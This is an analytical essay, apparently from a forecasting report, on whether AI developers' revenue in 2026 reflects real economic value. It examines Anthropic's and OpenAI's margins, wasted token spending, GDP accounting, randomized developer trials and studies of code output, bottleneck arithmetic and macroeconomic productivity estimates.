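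Nordhaus's 2.2 percent share can't be applied directly to AI revenue, because it measures profit above the normal return on investment. Dividing OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131 billion by 0.022 would give about $6 trillion of value a year, nearly 5 percent of gross world product, but most of that revenue pays for chips, electricity and staff. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so it had no profit above the normal return.

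Nordhaus's broader finding may still apply to AI. The share of value that innovators keep varies by industry, from almost nothing in weather forecasting to a large part in pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. He thought it was probably below average in computing and software, because information is cheap to copy and imitators arrive quickly. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights fit this description well. But very few companies can afford the compute to train a frontier model, and customers have so far paid a large premium for the best one.

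The share of AI's value that developers capture matters a great deal for premise 2. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus cites the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year, and cautions that this isn't the revenue available to developers. If AI did all of that work and competition pushed its price down to a tenth of the present cost, developers would earn $4 trillion a year. To earn $10 trillion, they would have to charge a quarter of the present cost. AI could therefore take over all knowledge work without its revenue reaching the $10 trillion that several forecasters use as a threshold.

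### Wasted spending and gains at others' expense

Companies sometimes pay for AI because managers want employees to use it, whether or not it helps. In early 2026, this became a fad called "tokenmaxxing", in which firms treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked its staff by token use and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process those tokens, said that "if your $500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong."

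By summer, many of these firms were cutting back. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped employees' use and that Amazon dropped its ranking. According to leaked audio described in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026), people at the consulting firm Accenture were using up large numbers of tokens just to turn PDFs into slides. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that costs were rising without a similar jump in productivity, and quotes Vincent Gusdorf of the credit-rating firm Moody's as saying, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI".

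Some of the harshest critics have their own products to sell. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said American businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value, but Palantir competes for the same budgets. Uber's experience is more informative. One of its executives said AI wasn't producing clear productivity gains for the money, and the company then limited spending to $1,500 a month per employee. That limit still allows up to $18,000 a year per employee, so Uber has not rejected the product.

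The cutbacks offer a rough test of how much spending was waste. If firms had been buying mostly useless tokens, revenue should have fallen once they started checking their bills. Anthropic's growth did slow sharply in the third quarter, and less waste may be one reason, but its revenue still rose 47 percent. Existing customers also kept increasing their spending. Their yearly increase was ninefold, up from about fivefold in the first quarter, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a summary of a discussion of the filing by the research firm SemiAnalysis. But a comparison with the previous year can hide a recent cut. A customer that increased its spending twelvefold by spring and then cut it by a quarter would still show a ninefold rise.

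At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. That was only a little over two months of sales at the time, so most of its revenue depends on customers choosing to keep using the product. This makes steady sales better evidence of value than they would be for a supplier with five-year contracts.

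Waste can also continue because the sums are still small for large companies. SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic accounts for less than 0.1 percent of total expenses, on average, at the Fortune 500 companies that buy from it. Executives may not look closely at a cost that small, but it would be much harder to overlook if it grew to 5 or 10 percent. Waste is therefore probably a smaller problem for forecasts of trillions in revenue than for today's figures.

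Some AI spending helps the buyer without adding value overall. Suppose two law firms compete for the same clients, and one spends $10,000 on AI to write better pitches. Any business it gains comes from the other firm. If the other firm then spends the same amount and each wins as many clients as before, the developer has gained $20,000 of revenue and the clients have gained nothing. This kind of competition is common in marketing and sales, which is one of the main uses of AI at European firms. Better marketing can also help customers find things they want, however.

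Other uses are more clearly harmful. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A scammer may find Claude worth the price, but the scammer's gain is money taken from victims.

### Whether developers sell below cost

Investors may also be paying for part of what customers use. Landymore argues that developers effectively subsidize tokens to attract customers, so prices could never be lower than they are today. The third-quarter results support this argument much better for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

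Both companies report an adjusted operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding certain costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's adjusted results from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. The full operating loss comes from a separate press report.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
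| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Operating loss with all costs included | $0.57 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Operating margin with all costs included | −3% | about −135% |

Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. It differs from the unadjusted result by about $3.1 billion. About $2 billion of this is charges for matching employees' donations, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so is presumably share-based pay. The donations have little to do with the cost of selling Claude, but share-based pay is a real cost, because Anthropic would otherwise have to pay more in cash. Counting share-based pay but not the donations gives a margin of about 8 percent.

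Anthropic was therefore covering its costs, which Lorica confirms include training new models. It began doing so only recently. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts adjusted operating income at $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, while Nolan gives an adjusted margin of 19 percent for the second quarter, or about $2.2 billion. The first quarter must then have had an adjusted loss of roughly $600 million, about 12 percent of revenue.

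Tokens sell for much more than they cost to produce. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic spends about $15 running its models for every $100 of sales, a gross margin of 85 percent. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, which gives the same margin. It could still be losing money on particular products, such as fixed-price subscriptions for very heavy users, but overall it isn't growing by selling tokens for less than they cost to serve.

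OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, even on adjusted figures that leave out about $2.6 billion of costs. OpenAI hasn't publicly said what those costs are, though they probably include share-based pay. Its margin improved from −150 percent in the second quarter, but its adjusted loss grew because revenue rose by $3.3 billion while adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion.

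Much of OpenAI's spending goes on research and on training future models, so a loss of this size doesn't prove that its prices are below the cost of serving customers. Sacra's estimate of a 33 percent gross margin suggests that revenue more than covers the cost of running the models. But revenue falls far short of covering the research that keeps those models competitive, and OpenAI has been cutting prices. Without investors, it would have to charge more or spend less on research, and either would probably reduce its sales.

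Subsidizing a sale doesn't raise revenue above the value to the customer. If a tool costs $30 to provide, sells for $20, and is worth $25 to its user, revenue understates the user's benefit by $5, although the sale still uses $5 more in resources than it creates in value. Subsidies are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that revenue can keep growing than to doubt that users benefit from AI.

### Why revenue is not a share of GDP

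A developer's contribution to GDP is its value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. If all of Anthropic's $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to outside suppliers, its value added was at most $7.1 billion, or 42 percent of revenue. Subtracting its other purchases, such as the commissions it pays cloud companies, would lower the figure further.

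At the October run rate, Anthropic's revenue equals 0.064 percent of gross world product, but by the same ratio its value added is at most 0.027 percent. The compute spending still counts toward GDP as value added at cloud companies, chip makers and power plants, so an estimate for the entire AI supply chain would be closer to the full revenue figure. Anyone who states AI's share of the economy therefore has to specify which companies are included.

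How AI spending is counted in GDP also depends on who buys it. When a household pays $20 for a ChatGPT subscription, the purchase counts as final consumption and enters GDP directly. When a business buys tokens, they count as an input, like paper or electricity, and statisticians subtract their cost from the business's output to calculate its value added.

For example, a design studio has sales of $1 million and buys $100,000 of supplies, so its value added is $900,000. It then spends another $50,000 on Claude. If its sales don't change, its value added falls to $850,000, while Anthropic and its suppliers gain $50,000 between them. GDP doesn't change, despite $50,000 of new AI revenue. If the studio instead uses Claude to take on $200,000 of extra work that nobody else would have done, GDP rises by $200,000, four times the AI revenue.

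Replacing workers with AI doesn't automatically raise GDP. If a design studio pays for Claude by cutting $50,000 of wages and produces the same designs, total output doesn't change until the people who lost that work produce something elsewhere. AI revenue could therefore grow for some time as companies spend on AI instead of wages, with little effect on measured output.

AI revenue of $10 trillion would equal about 8 percent of gross world product, but at Anthropic's present ratio of value added to revenue, the developers would contribute only about 3 percent. Total sales by the world's firms also far exceed gross world product, because they count inputs more than once. The price of bread, for example, includes the flour, and the price of the flour includes the wheat. So AI revenue could in principle match gross world product while people still did much of the world's work. You and Bye leave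 the exact relation between AI revenue and GDP open, but they add that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have dramatic effects. They are surely right, since that is several times what the world spends on oil.

### How the biases affect a forecast

As with accounting methods, a constant bias does little harm to a forecast that uses only the growth rate. If the ratio of value to revenue stays the same, both grow at the same rate. If revenue triples annually, a tenfold error in the estimated ratio shifts the forecast date for reaching a given level of value by only about two years.

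A bias that changes over time is more serious than a constant one. Suppose revenue triples each year while the value created per dollar of revenue falls by 20 percent a year. Value then grows 2.4-fold a year and takes 5.3 years to rise a hundredfold, while revenue takes 4.2 years.

Some evidence suggests that the ratio of value to revenue has been changing. Americans' consumer surplus from AI grew 58 percent in the year to July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about sixfold. The two measures cover different customers, since most of the new revenue came from businesses and much of it from other countries. Still, revenue grew because the developers had found customers who would pay much more, not because AI had become six times as valuable to ordinary American users.

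Waste probably distorted the growth rate too, since tokenmaxxing peaked during Anthropic's fastest growth, but waste can't explain most of that growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 5.7-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Even if none of the spending was wasted at the start and half was at the end, useful spending would still have almost tripled in six months.

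Price cuts, by contrast, tend to make revenue understate the value AI creates, because customers get more for each dollar. When prices fall quickly, revenue can stay flat while the amount of work AI does grows rapidly. This may partly explain OpenAI's two months without revenue growth, though nobody outside the company has the usage data to check.

Revenue almost certainly greatly understates what AI is worth to consumers today. For businesses, the evidence is too weak to tell whether revenue overstates or understates AI's value, because sales figures include both customers who waste tokens and customers who earn many times what they spend. If Anthropic is typical, a developer's revenue as a share of GDP overstates the developer's own contribution to GDP by at least a factor of two.

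For a forecast based on when AI revenue will reach $10 trillion, wasted spending is a much smaller uncertainty than the share of value that developers keep, because firms would eventually notice if they were spending trillions of dollars on tokens they didn't need.

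## The gap between adoption and measured productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. If AI revenue reflects work that AI does for its buyers, those buyers should be producing more per hour, and the increase should eventually appear in national statistics. Researchers have found increases, some of them large, but they are usually smaller for finished products than for single tasks, and smaller still for firms and whole economies.

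### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, the evaluator METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into several.

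Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had done so by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40 percent.

Part of the explanation is that the developers already knew their code very well, so they had little to learn from AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines, and the AI tools often missed unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

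The slowdown result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Their mistaken beliefs matter more today, because much of the other evidence on AI's usefulness comes from asking people how much it helps. These developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. The intervals run from a 38 percent saving to a 9 percent loss for the returning developers and from a 15 percent saving to a 9 percent loss for the new ones, so both include zero. These savings match the lower of the uplift estimates the AI Futures Project considered. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity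 experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds a saving of about 6 percent overall and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

METR considers its result unreliable, partly because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join, a problem METR probably made worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Some also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

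A trial can miss much of AI's benefit when developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of them and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is about 17 percent. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial measures a saving of only 10 percent. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

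A survey avoids the problem of refusals, but its results again depend on workers' beliefs, which may be mistaken. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR suspects that people now do tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data dashboard in an hour instead of two days and count this as an enormous speedup, although the project hardly needed a dashboard.

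Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### From written code to finished software

Company records have an advantage over both methods because they cover everyone's work and don't depend on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the product. The average active developer made 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

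AI may not explain all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months, they found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase appeared for everyone at once in early 2026, so it could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12 percent and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least with large, old projects.

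The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of changes they later reversed didn't rise. But people were checking much less of the code. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 percent. Reversals reflect only the mistakes that somebody notices, so a steady rate doesn't rule out damage that takes longer to appear, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

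Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of this spending replaced spending on Cursor, a rival tool that the company dropped. Even so, Anthropic's revenue from a customer like this can multiply while the customer's output grows only moderately. The purchase may still make sense, because $856 is about 7 percent of an average American developer's monthly wage, so a 10 percent gain in useful work would cover it.

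Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier to estimate the tools' effect at each stage between writing code and releasing a product.

| What developers produced | Amount after adopting all three kinds of AI tool, compared with no AI |
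|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The three kinds of tool are autocomplete, coding agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. The newer kinds added to the gains, but each increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases.

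Counting releases could understate the benefit, since a release may now contain more features or fewer bugs, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or customers need longer to find the good ones. The data omit software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where much of the value may be.

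A 30 percent gain is disappointing only compared with the gain in code. If every industry produced 30 percent more with the same workers after a few years of using AI, that would be the fastest productivity growth in modern American history.

### Bottleneck arithmetic

Speeding up one stage of a job helps only as much as the other stages allow. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in the 1960s about adding processors to a computer, and it applies to any job with several stages. If a stage takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

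new time = (1 − f) + f / s

Suppose coding is 30 percent of the work of making a product and becomes three times faster. Total time falls by only 20 percent, to 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 of the original, so the team can make 1.25 times as many products. Even if coding took no time, the team would still have to design, review, test and sell each product, so it could make only 1.43 times as many.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Output if that share is 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
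|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 3 times | 10 times | no limit |

Better coding models matter a great deal if the share is 90 percent, but soon stop making much difference if it is 30 percent. In the 90 percent case, the last 10 percent matters most.

This formula assumes that people can move their saved time to the slower stages. Demirer and colleagues use a different model, in which AI's output and later human effort are both inputs and an abundance of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version that gives the inputs equal weight is

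output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. The power of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, their estimate of how easily one input replaces the other. An elasticity of zero would mean the inputs can't replace each other at all. If code rises 2.8-fold and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent, compared with 26 percent if code were unlimited. On these numbers, developers already have nearly all the benefit that more code alone can bring.

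Reviewers' experience supports the idea that they are the bottleneck. In *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), 78 percent of 239 survey respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common. Scientific American reports that low-quality AI submissions are taking up core developers' time on some open-source projects.

The same arithmetic applies inside AI companies. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about conciseness is a weak point, because among the GitHub developers a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

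### Pay, hours and profits

Effects on whole firms are harder to find. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to government records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The paper compares chatbot users with similar non-users since ChatGPT appeared. Chatbots had no detectable effect on average pay or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots every day, or reported large gains from them, showed no difference.

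But pay and hours can stay the same when output rises. A worker who produces 5 percent more may get no raise, and 85 percent of the users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their hours wouldn't fall. The records also end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic launched Claude Code. The study is strong evidence that two years of chatbots hadn't changed average pay, but it is much weaker evidence about productivity and almost no evidence about agents.

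Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new kinds of tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to better-paid work, though too few had moved to raise average pay. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated an average time saving of 3 percent, which would be hard to detect in pay.

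Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries how AI had affected their firms' sales per employee over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no effect. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. American executives expected 2.25 percent, which is less than one percent a year.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives over the same winter. On average, the executives believed AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. But their answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment implied much smaller gains, of about 0.8 percent in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4 percent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the estimates differ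 because extra revenue arrives late and better quality doesn't yet appear in sales. The METR trial suggests another explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Small effects are unsurprising given how little most firms spend. The median firm in this survey had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee. Both surveys also came just before the surge in coding agents, so their backward-looking answers don't cover it.

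The most quoted figure on firms comes from a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at MIT, which said that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return on generative AI. The group interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 managers and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. Critics pointed out that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that projects counted as successes only if they had a marked, measurable effect soon after the pilot. The group also develops technology for connected AI agents, similar to what the report recommended as a remedy.

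The 95 percent figure is misleading as a failure rate for pilots. The report found that about 20 percent of organizations had piloted a specialized AI tool and 5 percent had put one into successful use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Most of the 95 percent had never piloted one. General chat assistants did much better. The survey of executives in four countries is far stronger evidence that most firms had seen little effect by the end of 2025.

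### Productivity in the whole economy

American productivity has been growing fairly quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate was only 3.6 percent, and *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) notes that a single quarter means little. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4 percent.

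US productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Some commentators credit AI with part of the improvement. But the period starts three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, and its growth rate is close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Baslandze and colleagues consider AI's role in the recent growth unclear.

A rough calculation indicates how large that role could be. About 40 percent of American workers use AI for their jobs. If each of them saved 3 percent of their time, as the Danish users did in 2024, the workforce would save 1.2 percent of its hours. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of the latest year's productivity growth by the same amount, from the figure in *Nonfarm business productivity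 up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent. A real effect of this size could therefore go undetected in the national figures.

If users saved 10 percent of their time and turned all of it into output, AI would have added about one percentage point a year to productivity growth. That is more than the whole improvement in growth since 2019, so the average gain is probably smaller, unless growth would otherwise have slowed.

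AI revenue also gives little reason to expect a visible boom yet. Even if every dollar OpenAI and Anthropic earned created ten dollars of output, AI would so far have raised world output by only about 1 percent. Their revenue has grown, but from almost nothing, so the weak national evidence of productivity gains doesn't contradict the revenue figures.

Economists disagree much more about the next decade. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gives the best-known low estimate. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on that work:

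4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The result is the cumulative ten-year rise in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, equipment as well as labor. Yotzov and colleagues list this alongside a much higher estimate by Briggs and Kodnani and one for Europe by Misch and colleagues. Baslandze and colleagues add two estimates by Aghion and Bunel.

| Estimate | Gain in productivity | Total after ten years |
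|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.66% over ten years | 0.7% |
| Misch and colleagues, for Europe | 1.1% over five years | about 2%, if the pace continued |
| Aghion and Bunel, using a method like Acemoglu's | 0.07 to 1.24 points a year | 0.7% to 13% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from earlier technological revolutions | 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | 8% to 14% |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5 points a year | 16% |

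The last estimate is for output per worker, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, most of the disagreement comes from economists' assumptions about AI rather than from economic theory, since Aghion and Bunel get nearly a twentyfold range from a method like Acemoglu's. If AI affected 20 percent of work and cut the cost of that work by 30 percent, Acemoglu's formula would give 6 percent instead of 0.66 percent.

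Acemoglu's estimate that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy's work by the early 2030s looks low. American workers already use generative AI for more than 5 percent of their working hours. Hours of use aren't the same as a share of the economy's work, but it would be surprising if AI affected so little of it by then.

None of these estimates describes transformative AI. Even the highest, a 16 percent productivity gain over a decade, falls far short of an industrial revolution. The estimates extrapolate from the effects of AI as an assistant. They leave out AI that replaces workers outright and speeds up research, the possibility that forecasters with short timelines care about most.

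### Slow reorganization

Economists saw a similar gap with computers. In 1987, when American firms were buying them in large numbers, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up in the 1990s, after firms had changed how they worked.

The usual explanation is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described. Firms that adopt a major new technology also have to retrain staff and redesign their work. Statisticians mostly don't count this investment as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

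Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $20 million a year. The firm buys AI, and five employees spend a year redesigning how it works. Output falls to $19 million, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. The year after the redesign, all 100 employees produce $22 million. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent that year, though the firm is only 10 percent more productive than before it bought AI.

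The electric motor is the classic example, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow diffusion. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew rapidly over the next decade. Many owners put off redesigning their factories until the old buildings wore out.

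If slow reorganization explains the present gap, firms that retrain staff and redesign work should pull ahead after a delay, and new firms should gain sooner because they have nothing to rebuild. The software company that He and colleagues studied fits this fairly well. Its developers' output rose by only about 12 percent when they started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. The Danish evidence fits less well, because workplaces that had invested in training and their own chatbots showed no effect on employment or pay, though two years may have been too short for one to appear.

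Slow reorganization, like slow adoption, could delay transformative AI by years but would hardly delay the Automated Coder. Revenue could also grow faster than productivity for years, as firms pay for tokens while they learn how to use them.

Even without a dip in productivity, it may be too early to tell. The Danish records stop in 2024, the executive surveys were finished by January 2026, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about ninefold since the start of 2026. If so, the next round of the same studies should find clearly larger effects, as METR did when it repeated its trial with newer tools. If nine in ten firms surveyed in 2028 still report no change in sales per employee, this explanation will no longer hold.

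### Unmeasured benefits and low-value work

Official statistics may also miss some of what AI produces, because they count free services poorly and can overlook improvements in quality, such as a clearer report that sells for the same price. If this were the main cause of the gap, users would value AI highly while measured output stayed flat, and the gap wouldn't close with time. AI would then be more important than the productivity figures suggest, and revenue might be the better guide to its progress.

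This can't explain much of the gap, though. Counting the whole estimated consumer surplus from AI as output would raise American GDP by only about 0.6 percent. Faulty national statistics also can't explain why developers took longer to finish tasks with AI in a trial that timed them directly.

Low-value use is a better-supported explanation. It predicts the large increases that several of the studies found in things that are easy to count, such as lines of code and new apps, and the much smaller increases in things that people pay for or use. It would also explain why workers report working three times as fast without becoming three times as valuable to their employers.

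Of the possible explanations, this one most weakens forecasts that extrapolate revenue. Firms that find they are paying for dashboards nobody needs will stop paying for them, as some did when they capped token use in 2026. Revenue would then fall below its trend even if the models kept improving. The shortfall wouldn't be direct evidence that AGI is far away, since people can also ask a very capable model to do pointless work.

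### Whether the gap shows a limit of AI

A more skeptical reading is that people can't get more out of AI because it is less capable than its benchmark scores suggest. Becker and colleagues regard the slowdown they measured as some evidence for this. They found that AI agents in early 2025 could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs would count such work as a success, but a developer would still have to finish it.

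On this view, people review AI's work because it makes mistakes that it doesn't detect, so the need for review is a result of AI's weakness rather than a separate obstacle. People will have to keep checking until AI becomes much more reliable. If so, forecasters should lengthen their timelines, because AI lacks the abilities it would need to replace human workers.

The usual reply is that today's studies measure AI as an assistant, while short timelines are about AI that works alone. An assistant's benefit is limited by the person it assists. If AI could also review, test and release the software, no human stage would remain to limit output. In the Amdahl table, making 90 percent of the work instant raises output tenfold, and automating the last 10 percent removes the limit. Productivity gains could therefore stay small for years and then grow very quickly, so small gains today would be poor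 evidence against large ones later. Demirer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say the constraint will loosen if AI's code needs less review or if AI takes over later stages.

There is some evidence that this has begun. The company He and colleagues studied handed much of its code review to AI, and the rate of reversals didn't rise. But the most autonomous tools in Demirer and colleagues' data raised the gain in commits only from 140 to 180 percent, and people still had to review the agents' output. The reply is also hard to test in advance, because if it is right, gains will stay small until the last human stage disappears.

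How long human review remains a bottleneck depends on why people still review AI's work. If they do it because AI makes too many mistakes, better models will remove the bottleneck, but forecasters disagree about how fast models will improve. Better models alone won't remove it if customers, insurers or regulators want a person to be responsible. That demand is probably weak for ordinary software and strong for medicine or aviation. A company that stopped human review entirely and recorded failures for several years would provide much better evidence than reversal rates do.

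Full autonomy also wouldn't remove bottlenecks other than human work. If half the time in an AI research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace, unless it also found ways to learn as much from fewer or shorter experiments. Factories, clinical trials and building sites have similar delays.
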